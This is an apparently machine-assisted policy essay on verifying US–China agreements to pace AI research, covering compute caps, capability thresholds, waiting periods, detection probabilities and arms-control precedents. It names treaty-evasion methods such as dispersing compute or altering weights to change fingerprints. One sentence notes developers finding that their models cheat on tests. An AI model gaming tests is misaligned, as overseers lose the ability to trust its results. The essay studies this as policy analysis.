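Whether a limit serves China's interests depends on its type. In IFP's conversion, the lead depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If both countries cut their research compute by half, the ratio stays at 16 and America keeps its lead. If both accept the same absolute ceiling, the ratio falls to 1 and the part of the lead that comes from compute eventually disappears. China would presumably ask for the ceiling and America for the equal percentage cut.

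A capability threshold favors China, because it stops American labs first and lets Chinese labs catch up. A waiting period might have almost no effect on China if it applied only to models that advance the world frontier, since Chinese models rarely do. The limits that Beijing could accept most easily are therefore the ones that would make America lose most of its lead.

China has one strong reason to accept a limit that preserves the American lead. If American companies automate their research first, a seven-month gap could become an enormous difference in capability. If China expects this, it might rather stay seven months behind a slow leader than a fast one. This reason gets stronger as evidence of American acceleration grows, although China could also respond by trying to automate its own research sooner.

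### Checking a cap on compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true, and calls a program that runs on AI chips a "workload". To verify a cap on research compute, an inspector has to find out how many chips the other side has and what workloads those chips run.

The number of chips is easier to check. Satellites and infrared sensors can find large data centres, and inspectors can compare the equipment inside with chip sales. But a country could divide its compute among many small sites. A hundred sites of ten megawatts each use as much electricity as a one-gigawatt campus and look far more ordinary. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarises an October article in *Qiushi* by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, who reports tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres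 apart was 98% as efficient as training at one site. If outsiders confirmed this at frontier scale, a country could cheat by dispersing its compute and lose very little speed, though the sites would still need fast connections that intelligence agencies could look for.

Small violations would gain a country little time. By IFP's conversion, a secret site that added 10% to a country's research compute would gain that country about two weeks. To gain 3.25 months, the country would have to double its research compute, which normally means building a large site and waiting for it to be finished.

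This reassuring result does not hold if the cap is very tight and the company already has the chips. Suppose a company may use only 5% of its compute to improve its models. It could double that amount by secretly moving another 5% of its chips from serving customers to research. Satellite pictures would show nothing new, and the company would benefit the same day.

An inspector might notice the change from the pattern of electricity use. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, whereas customer demand rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect, because it consists largely of the same kind of calculation as answering customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checks on a data centre's total power would be ineffective if the building also housed other power-hungry computing. It recommends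 separating AI from other workloads and keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspections could reveal secrets. It rates both measures as highly feasible within one to two years.

### Checking a capability threshold

An inspector can test any model that the developer hands over. Chinese developers usually release their best models openly, so American evaluators can download and test them without permission. It is harder to find out whether a developer has a better model it hasn't shared, because a finished model is a set of files, which a company can copy to another site or leave off every list it shows the inspector.

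Training such a model does take a great deal of compute, so inspectors could look for the training run instead. The developer would record its workloads, and the verifier would rerun a random sample to see whether the results matched. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of a company's reports about its declared computers are false, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false report, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. This method works well against a company that lies about computers it has declared, but it cannot sample computers the company never declared.

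Under a threshold, China also gains nothing by breaking the rule until its models reach that level. If American companies are still waiting there when Chinese ones arrive, the American lead is already gone, and a Chinese company that secretly continues pulls ahead immediately. Washington would then have no time for a slow investigation, however long its lead was when the agreement began.

### Checking a waiting period

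A waiting period is the hardest of these limits to verify between countries. During it, a company may run the model on its usual chips for safety tests and paying customers, but may not use it in research on the next model. Inspecting the building, counting the chips and measuring the electricity would not show whether the company was following this rule. The evidence is in logs, prompts and code, which are the secrets each side most wants to keep from the other. Embedded evaluators could read them inside American companies, but neither government is likely to let the other's officials read them.

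A company that cheats also benefits immediately. With a 90-day wait, the whole violation can be over before a quarterly inspection. While AI's help with research improves gradually, a Chinese company would have to cheat about 16 times to wipe out a seven-month lead, by the earlier estimate. If each violation had only a 20% chance of being discovered, the chance that all 16 would go undiscovered would be under 3%. After a sudden leap in research speed, three violations would be enough, and the chance that all three would go undiscovered would be 51%.

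Chips could in principle do some of the checking. A protected part of each chip would record the fingerprint of every model it ran, and the verifier would check whether the new model's fingerprint appeared outside the permitted tests. This would not reveal the model or its users' data. But it would cover only chips with the mechanism, and a company could evade it by changing the weights slightly, which would change the fingerprint. China would also have to trust a device in American chips, and the United States would have to trust one in Huawei's.

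### What IFP would build

The technology for such checks barely exists. IFP lists four approaches:

- Meters in data centres that record power use and a few other signals, from which an inspector infers the type of workload.
- Secure mechanisms in the chips, such as stronger versions of Nvidia's Confidential Computing.
- Automatic reruns of a small sample of workloads.
- AI inspectors, meaning trusted AI systems that read secret records, report only whether someone has broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

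IFP considers none of them mature. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the subject, and most of the promising ideas have not become working prototypes. The literature largely describes mechanisms that could be built. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, is a taxonomy of mechanisms for verification and enforcement. An added problem with AI inspectors is that both governments would have to trust the same model at a time when developers are finding that their models cheat on tests.

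IFP proposes that CAISI and the industry lead an AI Verification Consortium. The consortium would decide which properties of a workload governments need to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and advise diplomats on what they could realistically ask for. It would also set up hardware testbeds, because researchers cannot try to break a verification device without the chips it is supposed to monitor. An advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP hopes AI and cloud companies will lend much of the equipment.

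Prizes would reward solutions to narrow problems, such as recognising a type of workload from its power use. In a larger contest modelled on an actual agreement, each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt, sign mock agreements with the others, and win money for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, although a team on a small cluster has far fewer places to hide things than a government. The consortium would then coordinate a pilot data centre in which all the parts work together, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat it.

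IFP doubts that all of this will be ready in time. Until it is, a reliable agreement would depend on spies, large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. IFP also wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. That would fit within the vague promises made in Shenzhen, and neither side would have to slow down first.

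### Missiles, nuclear tests and uranium

Anthropic is right that missile silos are harder to hide than training runs, but missile treaties also had to deal with things that inspectors could not see. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added more. A cap on compute has the same weakness, because it limits what data centres can supply but leaves each side free to get more from that compute with better methods.

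Later treaties required more openness. The 1987 treaty that banned a class of medium-range missiles let each country station inspectors beside one of the other's missile factories for years. Because the ban was total, the inspectors' job was simpler, since finding a single banned missile would prove a violation. For the same reason, a complete halt to frontier training would be easier to verify than a speed limit that leaves the same data centres running.

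The 1963 ban on nuclear tests is a more encouraging example. IFP would like DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to repeat its Project Vela, which developed ways to verify the ban. Work on detection had begun before the treaty. The negotiators banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, partly because they could not agree on inspections to tell them from earthquakes. An AI agreement could likewise start with large declared data centres and leave rules on the use of models for later. The risk is that the uses left uncovered would matter most, because AI-assisted research needs no new building.

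The closest parallel is the inspection of nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency allows countries to use uranium for electricity and checks that none goes missing. It sets its detection deadlines according to how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb, from about a month for separated plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could keep similar accounts of chip time. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and its owner would have to report how they were used. However, a company can copy a model perfectly and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium.

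### How long each side could wait to find out

Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for President Reagan, held that verification had to catch only the important violations, and soon enough to deny the other side the benefit of them. For AI, the size of the lead determines how soon these violations must be caught.

Suppose the United States has a lead of *L* months, measured as progress at the normal pace. It keeps the agreement and advances at a fraction *h* of that pace, while China cheats and advances at *c* times the pace. After discovering the violation, American companies need *R* months to get back to full speed. The longest delay in detection that preserves the lead is

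*L* / (*c* − *h*) − *R*

months. If the limit halves the normal pace and the response takes two months, the formula gives:

| American lead | Cheat at the normal pace | Cheat at twice the pace | Cheat at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 5 months | 10 days | None |
| 7 months | 12 months | 2.7 months | None |
| 14 months | 26 months | 7.3 months | 1.1 months |

If China broke the limit but advanced at today's pace, a seven-month lead would leave a year to detect it, and intelligence agencies and occasional inspections might manage that. If China had secretly automated its research and was advancing five times as fast, even immediate detection would come too late, because responding takes two months. Doubling the lead more than doubles the time available for detection, since the response time stays the same. Early detection also means that a side loses less by being the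 only one holding back, so each side needs less trust in the other.

China's position is different, because it has no lead to lose. Its fear would be that secret American progress could widen the gap until the advantage became decisive. If that happens at a gap of *G* months, the delay China can tolerate is

(*G* − *L*) / (*c* − *h*) − *R*,

where *c* is now the pace of an American cheat. With a *G* of 12 months, a lead of seven and a cheat at the normal pace, China has eight months to find out. If the lead grew to ten months, America's tolerance would rise from 12 months to 18, but China's would fall from eight to two. A longer lead lets Washington accept weaker verification while giving Beijing a reason to demand more.

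A milder limit would give both sides more time to detect cheating. If the agreement slowed progress by a fifth instead of a half, a side that cheated by continuing at the normal pace would gain less each month. With a seven-month American lead, America would then have 33 months to detect cheating and China would have 23. That extra time disappears once one side can do research several times as fast as the other expects, so both governments would have the most room for error if they agreed on a limit before either had automated its research.
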